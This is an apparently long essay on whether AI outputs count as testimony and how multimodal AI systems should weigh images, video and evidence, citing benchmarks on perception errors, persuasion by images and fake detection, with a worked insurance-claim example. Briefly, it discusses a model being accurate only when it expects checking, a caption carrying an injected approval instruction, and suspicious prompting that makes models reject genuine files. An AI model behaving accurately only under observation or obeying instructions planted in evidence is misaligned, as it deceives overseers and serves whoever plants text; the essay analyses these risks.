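Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, argues that theories of testimony make three assumptions about the speaker. She must intend to tell someone something, others must be able to judge her as a rational and responsible person, and they must be able to trust her as well as rely on her. Freiman accepts that AI systems fail all three. He proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for output that meets three conditions:

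- It states a claim, or people can infer one from it.
- An AI generates it and an algorithm delivers it, with no person directly involved.
- The user experiences it much as she would experience testimony from a person.

A recorded announcement at a railway station doesn't qualify as AI testimony, and neither does a text message from someone's brother that a phone reads aloud, because no AI composed the words. Freiman traces questions of intention, trust and responsibility to the people and institutions behind the system. He acknowledges that it is hard to say who is responsible for what when many people have contributed, and leaves that problem for later work.

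Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, imagines a student who asks several language models for an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union, then submits the one she likes best. Her professor realises what she has done but still learns something about Soviet media. The essay may fail Freiman's second condition because the student chose it. The same problem affects most AI reports of events, because a person usually points the camera, trims the video or picks the best summary.

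Bell's more basic complaint is that we can put AI reports in a new category and still not know when to believe them. This is fair, although Freiman's category does at least direct attention to the people behind the system.

### Dropping the human conditions

Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, also rejects the extra category, but does so by arguing that AI output can be testimony once theories stop requiring a human speaker. Some existing theories come close to allowing this. Jennifer Lackey counts an act of communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey information or if a hearer reasonably takes it as conveying information. The second condition would seem to cover the app, but Lackey restricts testimony to persons. Freiman points out that testimony doesn't always require the speaker's intention. For example, readers learn from Sylvia Plath's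 diaries, although she didn't write them for the public.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) see no need to drop the conditions about the mind, because they think sophisticated language models meet them by having beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They reject arguments from low-level computation, such as the argument that a model is just a next-word predictor, and call this the "Just an X" fallacy. Yunlong Cao argued for the opposite view at the UC Irvine conference. He said that experts could in principle check every step of a program, so the program itself best explains the output and we need not suppose that a mind produced it.

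Dropping the human conditions makes it easier to call the app's output testimony, but gives the blind man no new reason to believe it. A theory of testimony that doesn't require human speakers needs something to replace the fear of exposure as a reason for trust. A good record in tests could fill that role, but the man could rely on the same record if he called the app an instrument.

### Beliefs, or only sentences?

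Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reject any comparison between a language model and a believer, claiming that models have no internal means of forming, holding or revising beliefs. On their account, a model selects likely continuations of a text without distinguishing true ones from false ones, and it cannot notice when it doesn't know something. They say a model that accepts images has only "derivative" access to the world, through numerical encodings it learned in training. They use "Epistemia" to mean the condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating evidence, and say it persists even when the answers are accurate.

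Cappelen and Dever published their defence of AI beliefs eight months earlier, but their objection to the "Just an X" fallacy still applies. Describing a model's calculations may not settle whether it has beliefs, just as describing a person's neurons may not settle whether the person does. A more practical reply is that the blind man's app can change its answer about the crossing if it is shown a second photograph in which the van has gone. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could say that the model has only conditioned its next words on new input. But then the dispute is about what to call a "belief", and the man can decide whether to cross without settling it.

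Part of their claim can be tested. They say that no internal signal of confidence lies behind a model's statements of uncertainty. If that were true of the app, "I can't tell" would appear about as often for sharp pictures as for blurred ones, which anyone could check with a few hundred photographs. If the phrase appeared mostly with pictures that the app would otherwise have misread, it would be useful information, whatever produced it.

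A system's statements about itself still need separate checking. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced how language models came to deny being conscious. The standard denial was almost absent from the text used in early training but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues used later. Šekrst argues that such statements are evidence only if they meet conditions of reference and causation. Roughly, the words must be about the thing in question, and that thing must help cause them.

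The same test is useful at the crossing. "There is a van" passes if the app said it because a van was in front of the phone. "I can see the road clearly" is partly a statement about the app itself, and may be only a phrase that training encouraged. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) criticizes people for treating AI systems as informants about facts while dismissing what they say about their inner states. Treating the two statements differently is somewhat excusable here, because a passer-by can check whether the van is there.

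Quattrociocchi and colleagues are more convincing about how audiences respond to confidence. They cite a mock-trial experiment in which jurors found confident witnesses more credible, and a later one in which people learned to discount misplaced confidence only through experience. An app that describes a murky scene as fluently as a clear one could mislead people in the same way, whether or not it believes anything.

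### Treating it as a witness where that helps

Bell assumes that present systems probably lack mental states, but sees no need to invent new concepts for them. He suggests reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human testifier in the same role, while remembering that the human is only a model for the system. He adapts rules for good analogies from the philosopher Mary Hesse. A conclusion about the person also applies to the system if the features that make it true of the person have counterparts in the system, and if no known difference between the two prevents it from applying.

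Suppose two AI summaries of a council meeting disagree about whether a motion passed. If two experts disagreed, people would compare their track records, look for bias and see what other experts think. The same advice applies to AI systems, since each of these checks has a counterpart for them. Bell also discusses Amber Ross's argument that people may sometimes rely on a system whose reasoning they can't follow, since they already rely on doctors in that way. If the system differs from a typical doctor, for instance by speaking without emotion, the user can imagine a doctor who does the same.

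Bell lists sincerity and practical vulnerability to the consequences of being wrong among the differences between people and AI systems. Rini's argument for trusting strangers depends on these features, so under Bell's rules it doesn't carry over to an app. Bell's method can therefore help the resident choose between two summaries with known records, but it can't justify giving an untested summary the benefit of the doubt. Bell accepts a similar limit, since he doesn't expect the model to work for questions about a system's internal constitution.

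### What the user does with the output

Iizuka focuses on the person using the machine rather than the machine itself. A user who believes what an output says regards its source as a testifier, while one who infers a different belief from it regards the source as an instrument. People can also treat each other as instruments. According to a famous story, the investor Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend buying shares, concluded that prices would soon fall, and sold his own.

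A source can be useful without being right, as long as its errors are stable. Someone who knows that a clock is always ten minutes fast can still use it to tell the time. If a blind man learns that his app calls every parked bicycle a motorcycle, he can hear "motorcycle" and believe only that there is something on two wheels. Such quirks are easier to learn in software than in people, because a user can ask software the same question fifty times without being rude, and millions of users can share what they find. But a developer may replace the underlying model overnight, and then the man's correction could introduce a mistake.

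Users who take outputs at face value can still be selective. Iizuka gives a simple formula. If a fraction a of the outputs is true, and the user correctly sorts true outputs from false ones with probability b, then the share of her resulting beliefs that are true is

ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)].

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.9, this gives 93%, so someone who filters well can form mostly true beliefs from a mediocre source. If b is only 0.6, the figure is 69%, and if she is guessing it stays at 60%. How well she filters depends on what else she has to go on. A resident who has followed the council for years will notice if a summary says the Greens voted for a car park. The blind man at an unfamiliar junction has much less to go on. Iizuka also warns that people may not recognise the signs of falsehood in AI output, particularly if its fluency leads them to treat it as human.

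At the UC Irvine conference, John Greco compared four models of learning from generative AI, in which the system is an external instrument, an artificial agent, an extension of the user, or part of a group agent. He suggested that different models might suit different technologies. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle which standard a user should apply. The blind man's app may be an instrument when he installs it, and after five years it may be as much a part of how he gets around as his cane. By then he may have stopped checking it. Treating the app as an extension of the user describes this habit but doesn't show that it is a good one.

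### Between a photograph and a witness

An AI description of a scene depends on the scene, as a photograph does. If a van in the scene drove away, a working app would stop reporting it, without anyone's beliefs having to change first. In this respect the description is more like the photographs in Walton's story of the explorer and the dinosaur than like the explorer's sketches. But the description also depends on patterns the model learned from other pictures, much as a witness's account depends on what she is used to seeing.

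Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cyclist at a crossing is four times as likely as a pedestrian to produce a certain kind of blur, but that pedestrians are nine times as common. The odds are then 9 to 4 that the blur is a pedestrian, or 69%. A photograph would show only the blur, but an app that always reports the more likely option will describe it as a pedestrian. That description will usually be right, but it will be wrong for every cyclist who produces such a blur. Learned expectations make descriptions more accurate on average but less accurate about unusual events, which are often the ones people argue about.

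The person who hears the report may also count the same expectation twice. If he treats "69% likely to be a pedestrian" as fresh evidence, and then adjusts for pedestrians being nine times as common, he arrives at odds of about 20 to 1, or 95%. The right figure is still 69%, because the app's figure already includes that adjustment. Human witnesses cause the same problem when they report a conclusion instead of what they saw.

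A description is also less rich, in Abell's sense, than a photograph, because it leaves out most of what was there. A photograph of the crossing might show a child behind the van whom nobody thought to mention. If the app keeps the picture, the man can ask whether anyone is near the van, and the app can examine the picture again. A witness can only consult her memory, which may have changed since. So the app's report is easier to check than most testimony, but only while the picture exists and only on points somebody thinks to raise.

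### Enhanced pictures

Software that sharpens a picture combines information from the scene with learned expectations in the same way, but the result looks like a photograph. Pictures differ in how much of their detail comes from light recorded from the scene. In some, all of it does, but in most digital photographs the camera has estimated some of the colour. A phone that fills in digits on a number plate relies much more on estimation. A picture generated from a witness's words has no detail recorded from the scene, so it is no closer to a photograph than a police artist's sketch is.

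A detail's place on this scale depends on whether it would have come out differently if the scene had been different, so details in one picture can belong in different places. The colour of the car that hit the driver may come from the lens, while one character on its plate comes from the software. If the software would have drawn an 8 whether the plate had an 8 or a B, then the 8 in the picture doesn't favour either character (its likelihood ratio is 1), however sharp it looks. A police officer who knew this could search for both plates, and would then be treating the picture as an instrument in Iizuka's sense.

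Such pictures don't fit easily into Freiman's category of AI-testimony. He allows images to carry claims, but he requires the user to experience AI-testimony much as she would testimony from a person, and a sharpened number plate doesn't seem like someone telling her something. If the same phone said aloud that the plate ended in 8, making the same mistake for the same reason, its output would qualify. The picture is probably more misleading than the spoken claim, because the driver recognises it as a photograph and has no cue that part of it is a guess. Keeping the unsharpened original would at least let someone else see that the plate was blurred.

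### Does passive regulation reach an AI system?

Penalties in training, repeated testing, stored logs, and the developer's fear of losing lawsuits or customers might help keep an AI system's reports accurate, as the risk of being recorded does for a speaker's.

Penalties in training are the closest equivalent to punishment. Trainers can score a model's descriptions and adjust the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a description the trainers like scores 1, an admission of uncertainty scores 0, and a false description scores −5 if they catch it and 1 if they don't. If they catch one false description in ten, a false description scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average, so training still favours it over admitting uncertainty. Trainers would have to catch more than one in six for training to favour the admission. The arithmetic is similar for the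 lying speaker, but the model's penalties are applied before the blind man opens the app. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that such training only adjusts statistical tendencies and gives a model no goals of its own. If so, its effect is more like a habit of truthfulness than a fear of exposure. Such a habit can be just as valuable, but it extends only to the mistakes that trainers could recognise.

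But if Cappelen and Dever are right that a model can want things and plan for them, the threat of exposure might affect it much as it affects people, including in ways nobody wants. A person who is honest only for fear of cameras has a reason to lie where there are none. Similarly, a model that was accurate only to avoid penalties would be accurate only when it expected somebody to check.

Repeated testing can give users evidence of how reliable an AI system is, even though the system has no motive to be accurate. Someone can show an app ten thousand street scenes and count its errors, which nobody could do with a passer-by. If an app has a long record of such tests, the missing motive matters less, as long as the test scenes resembled the ones its users meet and the app behaves in use as it did in the tests.

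Stored logs make later correction possible. If the blind man walks into a van that his app failed to report, a log could show what the app told him. A signed log would serve him better than a screenshot of the conversation, which the developer could dismiss as fabricated. Investigators would also need the picture the app was describing, because the log wouldn't show what was on the street. But saving every picture would create a visual record of his daily life, including everyone he passed.

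The people who sell the app can fear these consequences, even though the app cannot. Sanford Goldberg, whom Freiman cites, notes that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or the way they used the program rather than the computer. A company that expects users to keep evidence of its mistakes has a reason to reduce them, so passive regulation in Rini's sense can work on its managers. But the pressure on them mostly concerns average performance. A passer-by who says the road is clear knows who will be hurt if she is wrong. A company whose app makes ten million reports a day may never hear about one bad one, and it may gain more customers from confident answers than it loses through rare mistakes. It may also have a stake in how its app describes certain events, such as a crash involving one of its delivery robots.

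### What depends on the answer

A single report is equally good evidence whether or not people call it testimony. To judge a report of a van, the blind man needs to know how much more often the app reports one when it is there than when it isn't. Even *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, which argues that language models lack the intentions their words would need to mean anything, allows that people can gain true beliefs and knowledge from their outputs. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated station announcements "fake testimony", but accepts that a traveller who learns that the voice is automated may have as good a basis as before for believing the announcement.

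The classification matters more when the man has no such figures. If the app's output is testimony, non-reductionism might permit him to believe an app he installed this morning, as long as he has no reason to doubt it. If it is an instrument reading, Sosa's account requires some ground for thinking that the app works. Requiring such a ground is safer, because a new app has no reputation to protect and its maker may never learn of a mistake. *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, arguing that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances but not a credible standard testifier. A user could then rely on a system for a task it has proved able to do, without giving it the general trust he gives strangers.

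It also affects which doubts are worth pursuing. The man might wonder whether a passer-by was joking or wanted to get rid of him. With an app, he would do better to ask about the light, the last update and what its maker stands to gain. Two passers-by who agree usually give him two pieces of evidence, but two apps that run on the same model may give him little more than one because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

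Responsibility changes again when someone passes a report on. If the resident who missed the council meeting sends her neighbours the AI summary as an account of what the council decided, they will take it as her word. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on an online forum, objects to this practice because people who assert something should stake some of their reputation on it and be ready for questions. The neighbours can question the resident, and she will lose some of their trust if the summary is wrong about the decision. So passive regulation does work on her, giving her a reason to check the relevant part of the video before sending the summary.

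## How should an AI system weigh images, audio and video?

The resident can check the vote in the video before she forwards an AI summary of the council meeting. The system that wrote the summary had fewer ways to check anything. It wasn't at the meeting, so it has no memory to compare with the video. It often can't question whoever sent the file, and it may never find out whether its answer was right. Many AI systems also have to answer within seconds, from the file and a line or two of text, while an editor who doubts a clip can call the sender and wait a day.

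An AI system has to determine what a file shows, whether it is genuine, and whether it supports the claim that came with it. On 3 January 2026 President Trump announced that American forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and pictures of armed guards leading him across an airfield soon spread online. The European Broadcasting Union's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* used a watermark detector to confirm that Google's AI tools had made some of them. Tuquero (2026), in *After Nicolás Maduro's capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral*, reports that an X user said he had made another with AI. That picture showed soldiers in fatigues, but the agents in authentic pictures weren't wearing fatigues.

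American forces really had captured Maduro. A system that correctly called these pictures fake would still have been wrong to conclude that the capture never happened. In the terms used earlier, the fakery undercuts the pictures as evidence but doesn't rebut the claim that he was captured.

### Seeing what is there

Multimodal models, which take in images, audio or video as well as text, describe most pictures correctly but still make elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them about images. One image question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of the picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of all the questions correctly on a single try, better than people working alone, who got 90.8% of the original questions right.

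The models are less consistent than those scores suggest. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and when a model had to answer all four correctly on four tries each, the average for the top five fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%), and models repeatedly had trouble with objects that were partly out of sight. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test with 2,876 questions, also found consistent weaknesses in visual tasks that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had got wrong, so their results are a better guide to which mistakes to expect than to how often models fail in ordinary use, which they exaggerate.

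These mistakes matter in a system that reports events, because people often use recordings to find out which way a car was going or how many men were in a room. Longer reasoning doesn't help much. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, the share of groups it answered perfectly rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. Presumably the extra reasoning uses only what the model has already taken from the picture, and can't recover an object the model missed.

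Asking the same model again catches only some errors. About half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got right on some tries, but the other half came from questions it got wrong on all six. Asking a different model may not help. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes a photograph of horses pulling ploughs, in which the chains are taut. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that the chains hung slack. Elorian presumably chose striking examples, so this doesn't show how often models agree on a mistake, but it does show that nine matching answers can be no better evidence than one.

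A model's hedges would be useful if they appeared mainly when it was wrong. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. An AI judge counted the hedges, and a second judge found fewer but ranked the companies in the same order. Neither judge counted hedges in correct answers, though. If Anthropic's models also hedged in 39% of those, a hedged answer would be no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

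### Poor footage

Blur and glare cause further errors, often without making a model sound less sure. He, Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Confidence-Aware Tool Orchestration for Robust Video Understanding*, call this the "Blind Trust Problem". They degraded videos of city scenes with motion blur, noise, glare, obstructions and low light, and asked models questions about places and routes. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 44.3% to 38.1%, and that of GPT-4o from 37.4% to 32.2%. The questions were hard even on clean video, and newer models have since overtaken both of these. On earlier benchmarks cited in the paper, accuracy fell further, by 15 to 30 percentage points, while the models' stated confidence hardly changed.

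One of their examples is dashcam footage of a junction on a rainy evening. Headlights cause glare, the wipers blur some frames, and a truck blocks the view in others. When asked which vehicle ran the red light, a standard model correctly picked out a white sedan but gave its number plate as B8C-394 instead of B-7742-XK.

He and colleagues built a system that judges the quality of each frame before relying on it. Software scores the frames for blur, brightness and obstruction, then selects those that are both clear and relevant to the question. Separate tools detect objects, follow movement or read text in the selected frames. Each result gets a confidence score:

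confidence = the tool's own certainty × the reliability of its frames.

The reliability figure is an average over the worst third of the frames, so a few sharp frames can't make up for several bad ones. If the text reader gives a number plate a confidence score of 0.9 but the worst frames average 0.5, the system multiplies the two and lowers the confidence to 0.45. One version of the system answered 50.7% of questions correctly across two benchmarks, and 43.1% when it ignored frame quality. The best version's accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.3% on degraded video.

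The system then sorts its results into three levels of confidence. High-confidence results determine the answer. The system keeps medium-confidence results only if they agree with that answer, and uses low-confidence results only when it has nothing better, in which case it must state the remaining uncertainty.

The rule for medium confidence is hard to defend when the answer matters. Suppose clear frames show a white car crossing the junction under a red light, and slightly blurred frames from a moment earlier show the light was amber when the car passed the line. Under this rule, the system would discard the blurred frames because they conflict with the clear ones, even though only the blurred frames show the car passing the line. It would do better to give weaker evidence less weight, whichever side it supports.

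### Pictures that persuade without proving anything

A picture can also influence a model's answer without adding any evidence. In *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models*, Plebe, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested four models on political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. According to an earlier version of the paper, *I'll believe it when I see it* (2025), the test used 100 true claims and 100 false ones. Each claim appeared as a social media post, first as text alone and then with a picture, and the models had to decide whether to reshare it.

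Adding the picture raised resharing by a relative 14.5% for false news and 5.3% for true news, so a 40% resharing rate for false news would rise to about 46%. In the earlier version, the increase for false news was 24.8% for Qwen2-VL and 21.3% for GPT-4o-mini, while Claude 3 Haiku reshared slightly less. All four models tested are now old.

It is unclear how much this result reveals about what models accept as true. The models often refused to deal with controversial stories, so the researchers instead asked them how a user described to them would respond. People find claims more credible when a picture comes with them, so a model that predicted more sharing may have been right about the user. The result matters most for agents that post on someone's behalf.

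Qiu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MMPersuade*, tested acceptance more directly. In 150 of their 450 scenarios, a model that had answered a factual question correctly went through ten rounds of scripted arguments for a wrong answer. The arguments came as text alone, as text with a description of an image, or as text with the image itself. AI had made all the images, which included infographics, news photographs and screenshots of online discussions. The researchers repeatedly checked whether the model now gave the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. If it did, they scored the result as

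probability of the wrong answer ÷ number of rounds it took.

A model that switched in the second round and gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.9 would score 0.45, and one that never switched would score 0. With text alone, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.057. Describing the images raised this to 0.096, and showing them raised it to 0.186. Llama 4 Maverick rose from 0.101 with text alone to 0.331 with images, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.134 to 0.193. Images raised scores most when the argument appealed to logic or credentials. *Seeing is Believing?*, a later version of the paper, reports that more capable models resisted harmless persuasion better but were more susceptible to misleading images, so making models more capable may not solve the problem.

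An AI system should give an infographic that anyone could make with an image generator no more weight than the sentence it illustrates. People can generate one for a false claim as easily as for a true one, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. A model that becomes more confident in the claim after seeing the infographic is mistakenly treating it like a camera recording.

Text can also mislead a model about a picture. Zhang, Ding and colleagues, in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, paired questions about images with persuasive text that contradicts what the images show. A system should not always trust one source over the other. It has to work out which source could have registered the fact in dispute. If a driver writes that the traffic light was green and a clear photograph shows it red, the system should go by the photograph. But if he writes that the photograph is from last year, the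 colour of the light has no bearing on whether he is right.

### Genuine footage, false conclusions

Many videos mislead without being fabricated. One may show a real kitchen experiment that proves nothing about the food. For *Probing Multimodal Large Language Models on Cognitive Biases in Chinese Short-Video Misinformation*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 100 misleading and 100 truthful videos about food, household products and health. Eight models rated each video on a seven-point scale from certainly factual to certainly misinformation. The researchers converted the ratings into a score on which 100 means confident and correct, and 0 means neutral or wrong.

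Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 71.5, and OpenAI's o3 scored lowest, at 35.2. Qwen-VL-Max scored 80.0 on truthful videos but 21.7 on misleading ones, because it tended to accept videos as true. o3 had the opposite problem. It scored 54.0 on misleading videos but only 16.3 on truthful ones, because it rarely confirmed that a video was accurate. Such caution protects users from falsehoods but gives them very little information they can rely on.

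Models had the most trouble with videos with faulty reasoning. They also failed to recognise some misinformation that had once been true. For example, one video warns about toxic substances in non-stick pans. Huang and colleagues say modern materials have made this warning obsolete, but the Qwen models did not identify it as misinformation.

The researchers also tested sound by giving the models a written transcript. The models scored 45.9 on average, compared with 55.3 for the pictures alone. A transcript leaves out accents, hesitation and background noise. It also reads the same whether the voice was real or cloned, so a system that receives only a transcript can't tell which it was.

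In another test, the models received a written version of each claim, with or without the name of the channel that posted it. Some channels belonged to organisations that the platform had verified, such as government agencies and state media. For these channels, adding the name raised the average score on true claims from 61.4 to 71.5 and lowered it on false claims from 47.1 to 36.8. The result for false claims seems to be based on only about six videos.

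Huang and colleagues call this authority bias, but some of it is reasonable. Across all the channels, names raised the score on true claims from 64.5 to 70.0 and left the score on false ones at about 66, so on balance they helped. Harris likewise advises people to judge a video partly by who presents it. But when the researchers shuffled the names, two models gave more credit to any claim, true or false, that carried the name of a channel from the truthful set. A swindler can exploit this by typing a ministry's name into a caption. The system should therefore give weight to a channel's name only after confirming that the channel posted the video.

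High view counts did less harm than the paper's conclusion suggests. The researchers told four models that misleading videos had between 100 and 10 billion views. Higher counts didn't make the models more likely to believe the videos, and the models' scores went up.

### What suspicion costs

Telling a model to be suspicious can make it reject real videos along with fakes. *Cognitive Inception* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When asked simply whether difficult videos were real or AI-generated, the model accepted 99% of the real ones but caught only 19% of the AI-generated ones. When the prompt told it to treat every input as a deception, it caught all the fakes but accepted only 1% of the real videos, so its answers were almost no help in telling the two apart.

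In their own method, Inception, one agent looks at the picture or video and lists reasons to think it is fake. Another agent examines each reason and marks it valid, invalid or undecided. Undecided reasons go back to the first agent, which looks again for the missing detail. With GPT-4o, the system calls the file fake if even one reason is valid.

The table turns their results into the likelihood ratios used earlier.

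| GPT-4o's task and method | Genuine files accepted | Fakes caught | Ratio for "genuine" | Ratio for "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult videos, plain question | 99% | 19% | 1.2 | 19 |
| Difficult videos, Inception | 92% | 56% | 2.1 | 7 |
| Images, plain question | 98% | 56% | 2.2 | 28 |
| Images, Inception | 51% | 86% | 3.6 | 1.8 |

Suspicion makes a verdict of "genuine" more informative, because the system must rule out more reasons to doubt a file before giving it. But it makes a verdict of "fake" less informative, and much less informative for images. When asked plainly, GPT-4o rarely called an image fake, and was nearly always right when it did. With Inception, it called half of the genuine images fake.

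Overall accuracy on images still rose, from 69% to 76%, because about 70% of the images in the test were fake. Most collections contain a smaller share of fakes. Suppose a system checks 1,000 images, of which 20 are fake. With the plain question, it would flag 11 fakes and about 20 genuine images. With Inception, it would flag 17 fakes and 480 genuine images, and the people who sent those 480 would have to prove they weren't lying. Its accuracy would fall from 97% to 52%.

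Catching more fakes doesn't always mean rejecting many more genuine videos. On a different set of videos, Inception raised the share of fakes caught from 55% to 84%, while the share of genuine videos accepted fell only from 95% to 92%. Developers therefore have to measure how often their system misses fakes and how often it rejects genuine files, using the kind of file it will receive, and repeat the test when the model or the fakes change.

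### News from after the training date

Models can also reject true reports because their training data predates the event. Hours after the raid in Venezuela, *Wired* asked several AI services why the United States had invaded the country and captured Maduro. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Perplexity also got it wrong, while Claude and Google's service did not. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* notes that *Wired* used the free default versions of the chatbots, as most people do.

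According to Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Claude first replied that the invasion and capture hadn't happened as of its "knowledge cutoff in January 2025". It then searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events.

A model whose training data ends in January 2025 contains no reports of a raid in January 2026, whether or not the raid took place. This lack of information has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence against the raid. The model could still reasonably start from a low probability, since governments rarely seize foreign presidents. That low probability is a good reason to search before answering, but it doesn't justify a flat denial. A system that can't search should give the date when its information ends and leave the question open.

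The magazine asked about the raid in words. The same mistake could be harder to notice if a user supplied genuine footage. A system that had already ruled the event out could easily explain the footage by calling it AI-generated, and GPT-4o readily gave reasons to doubt genuine videos when its prompt told it to. The user would then see a list of supposed visual flaws and might never learn that the verdict came from outdated information.

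### A fire at a warehouse

Suppose an insurance company uses an AI agent to handle claims. A furniture dealer sends the agent a form and a 40-second phone video, claiming $400,000 for 600 sofas that burned in his warehouse overnight. The agent can pay, ask for further checks or refuse. The numbers in this example are invented.

The agent should begin by having a model describe the video without seeing the form. A model that has just read about 600 sofas may mistake shapes in the smoke for sofas. Kelly and colleagues found a related mistake in 8% of wrong answers, in which models solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise and missed the detail that mattered. Here, the model describes flames behind a loading door numbered 7, some large wrapped objects, and a man's voice saying that everything is gone. A caption reads "Total loss confirmed by fire service".

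The caption is only a statement by whoever added it, so the agent should report it as unconfirmed and look for the fire service's own record. If the caption had instead told the agent to approve the claim, the agent should have reported that instruction without following it, because sending evidence doesn't give someone the right to direct the agent.

The agent then has to judge whether the video is genuine. It has no signed provenance record, but that means little because most phones don't produce one. A valid record with last night's date would make it unlikely that the dealer had reused footage of an older fire. The agent also has to consider the dealer's motive, since he stands to gain $400,000. And because the company asks for a video with every claim, anyone who invents a fire knows he has to supply one.

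Suppose 95% of such claims follow a real fire, so the odds of a real fire are 19 to 1 before anyone watches the video. Suppose also that honest claimants send a convincing video 80% of the time. When fabrication was difficult, perhaps 1% of dishonest claimants could send one, so the video had a likelihood ratio of 80. If 80% of them can send one now, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 19 to 1. The video is then useful mainly because it commits the dealer to details that other people can check, such as the number on the door.

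The agent can get much better evidence from the fire service, as long as it looks up the contact details itself instead of taking them from the form. Suppose the service has a record of 95% of real fires, and a mistaken or unrelated record exists for 1% of invented ones. A record is then 95 times as likely if the fire was real, so finding one raises the odds of a real fire to about 1,800 to 1. If there is no record, the probability of a fire falls to 49%. An alarm company's log or a neighbour's camera footage could help in the same way. A second AI model's opinion of the same video is a much weaker check, because the second model may make the same mistake as the first.

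Even if the fire is confirmed, 600 sofas may not have been in the building. The video shows only a few wrapped objects near one door, and the dealer could have moved most of his stock out the week before. To check how much stock burned, the agent needs delivery notes and sales records, and perhaps an adjuster to count the metal springs in the ashes. The video also doesn't show who started the fire.

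How much the agent should check depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a check costs $1,000, including the harm that the delay does to an honest dealer, and always exposes an invented fire. Paying at once has an expected loss of 5% × $400,000 = $20,000, so the agent should check. Once the fire service has confirmed the fire, the expected loss from an invented fire is only about $220, so another check on that point isn't worth the money. For a claim of $2,000, the expected loss would be $100 before any check, and the agent could pay based on the same video. If the delay might put the dealer out of business, a check costs far more than $1,000, and the company might pay part of the claim while it waits.

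An AI agent needs stronger evidence to refuse a claim than to request checks. Suppose honest claimants always send genuine videos, dishonest ones always send AI-generated ones, and the agent uses software that performs as Inception did on difficult videos. The software is then seven times as likely to flag an AI-generated video as a genuine one, so a flag raises the probability that the fire was invented from 5% to 27%. If the agent refused every flagged claim, nearly three in four of the people it turned away would have had a real fire. A flag is a good reason to contact the fire service before paying.

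Finally, the agent has to write a report that the adjuster can use. The report should separate what the model detected from what the agent inferred and from what other people told the agent.

| Statement | Basis | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Flames are visible behind loading door 7 | Seen in clear frames, seconds 3 to 31 | The video may not be genuine |
| At least 12 large wrapped objects stand near the door | Counted in the video | Smoke covers part of the group, and the count may be wrong |
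| The building is the dealer's warehouse | Inferred from the door and last year's inspection photographs | Another unit may have a similar door |
| A fire occurred there overnight | Fire service record | Very little |
| The warehouse held 600 sofas | The dealer's statement | The video neither supports nor contradicts this |

A single figure such as "87% likely to be valid" would combine these statements, so the adjuster couldn't tell whether the doubt concerned the fire or the furniture. She should also receive the original video so she can look at the frames herself. If a neighbour's camera later shows that the burning door belonged to the unit next door, she will know that the third line is wrong and that she has to ask the fire service which unit its record refers to.

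## How far should people trust an AI system's report of events?

Trust in a source is calibrated when it matches how often the source is right about that kind of question. An insurance adjuster reading an AI agent's report on a warehouse fire should therefore trust some lines more than others. If such agents are right nine times in ten about whether a video shows flames, and six times in ten about how many objects are in the smoke, she should be 90% confident in what the report says about flames and 60% confident in its count of objects.

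A chatbot's average accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy on disputed events. Suppose a chatbot answers 950 of 1,000 questions about events correctly. Of the 1,000, 900 concern settled matters, such as who won last year's mayoral election, and it gets 882 of them right, or 98%. The other 100 concern breaking news or disputed footage, and it gets 68 right. Its maker can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, but a reader who applies that figure to every answer will trust the chatbot slightly too little on settled matters and far too much on breaking news and disputed footage. The average for her own questions will probably be lower too, because people tend to ask about a video when they already doubt it. If half of her questions are about breaking news or disputed footage, the chatbot will answer only about 83% of them all correctly.

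### Answers about the news

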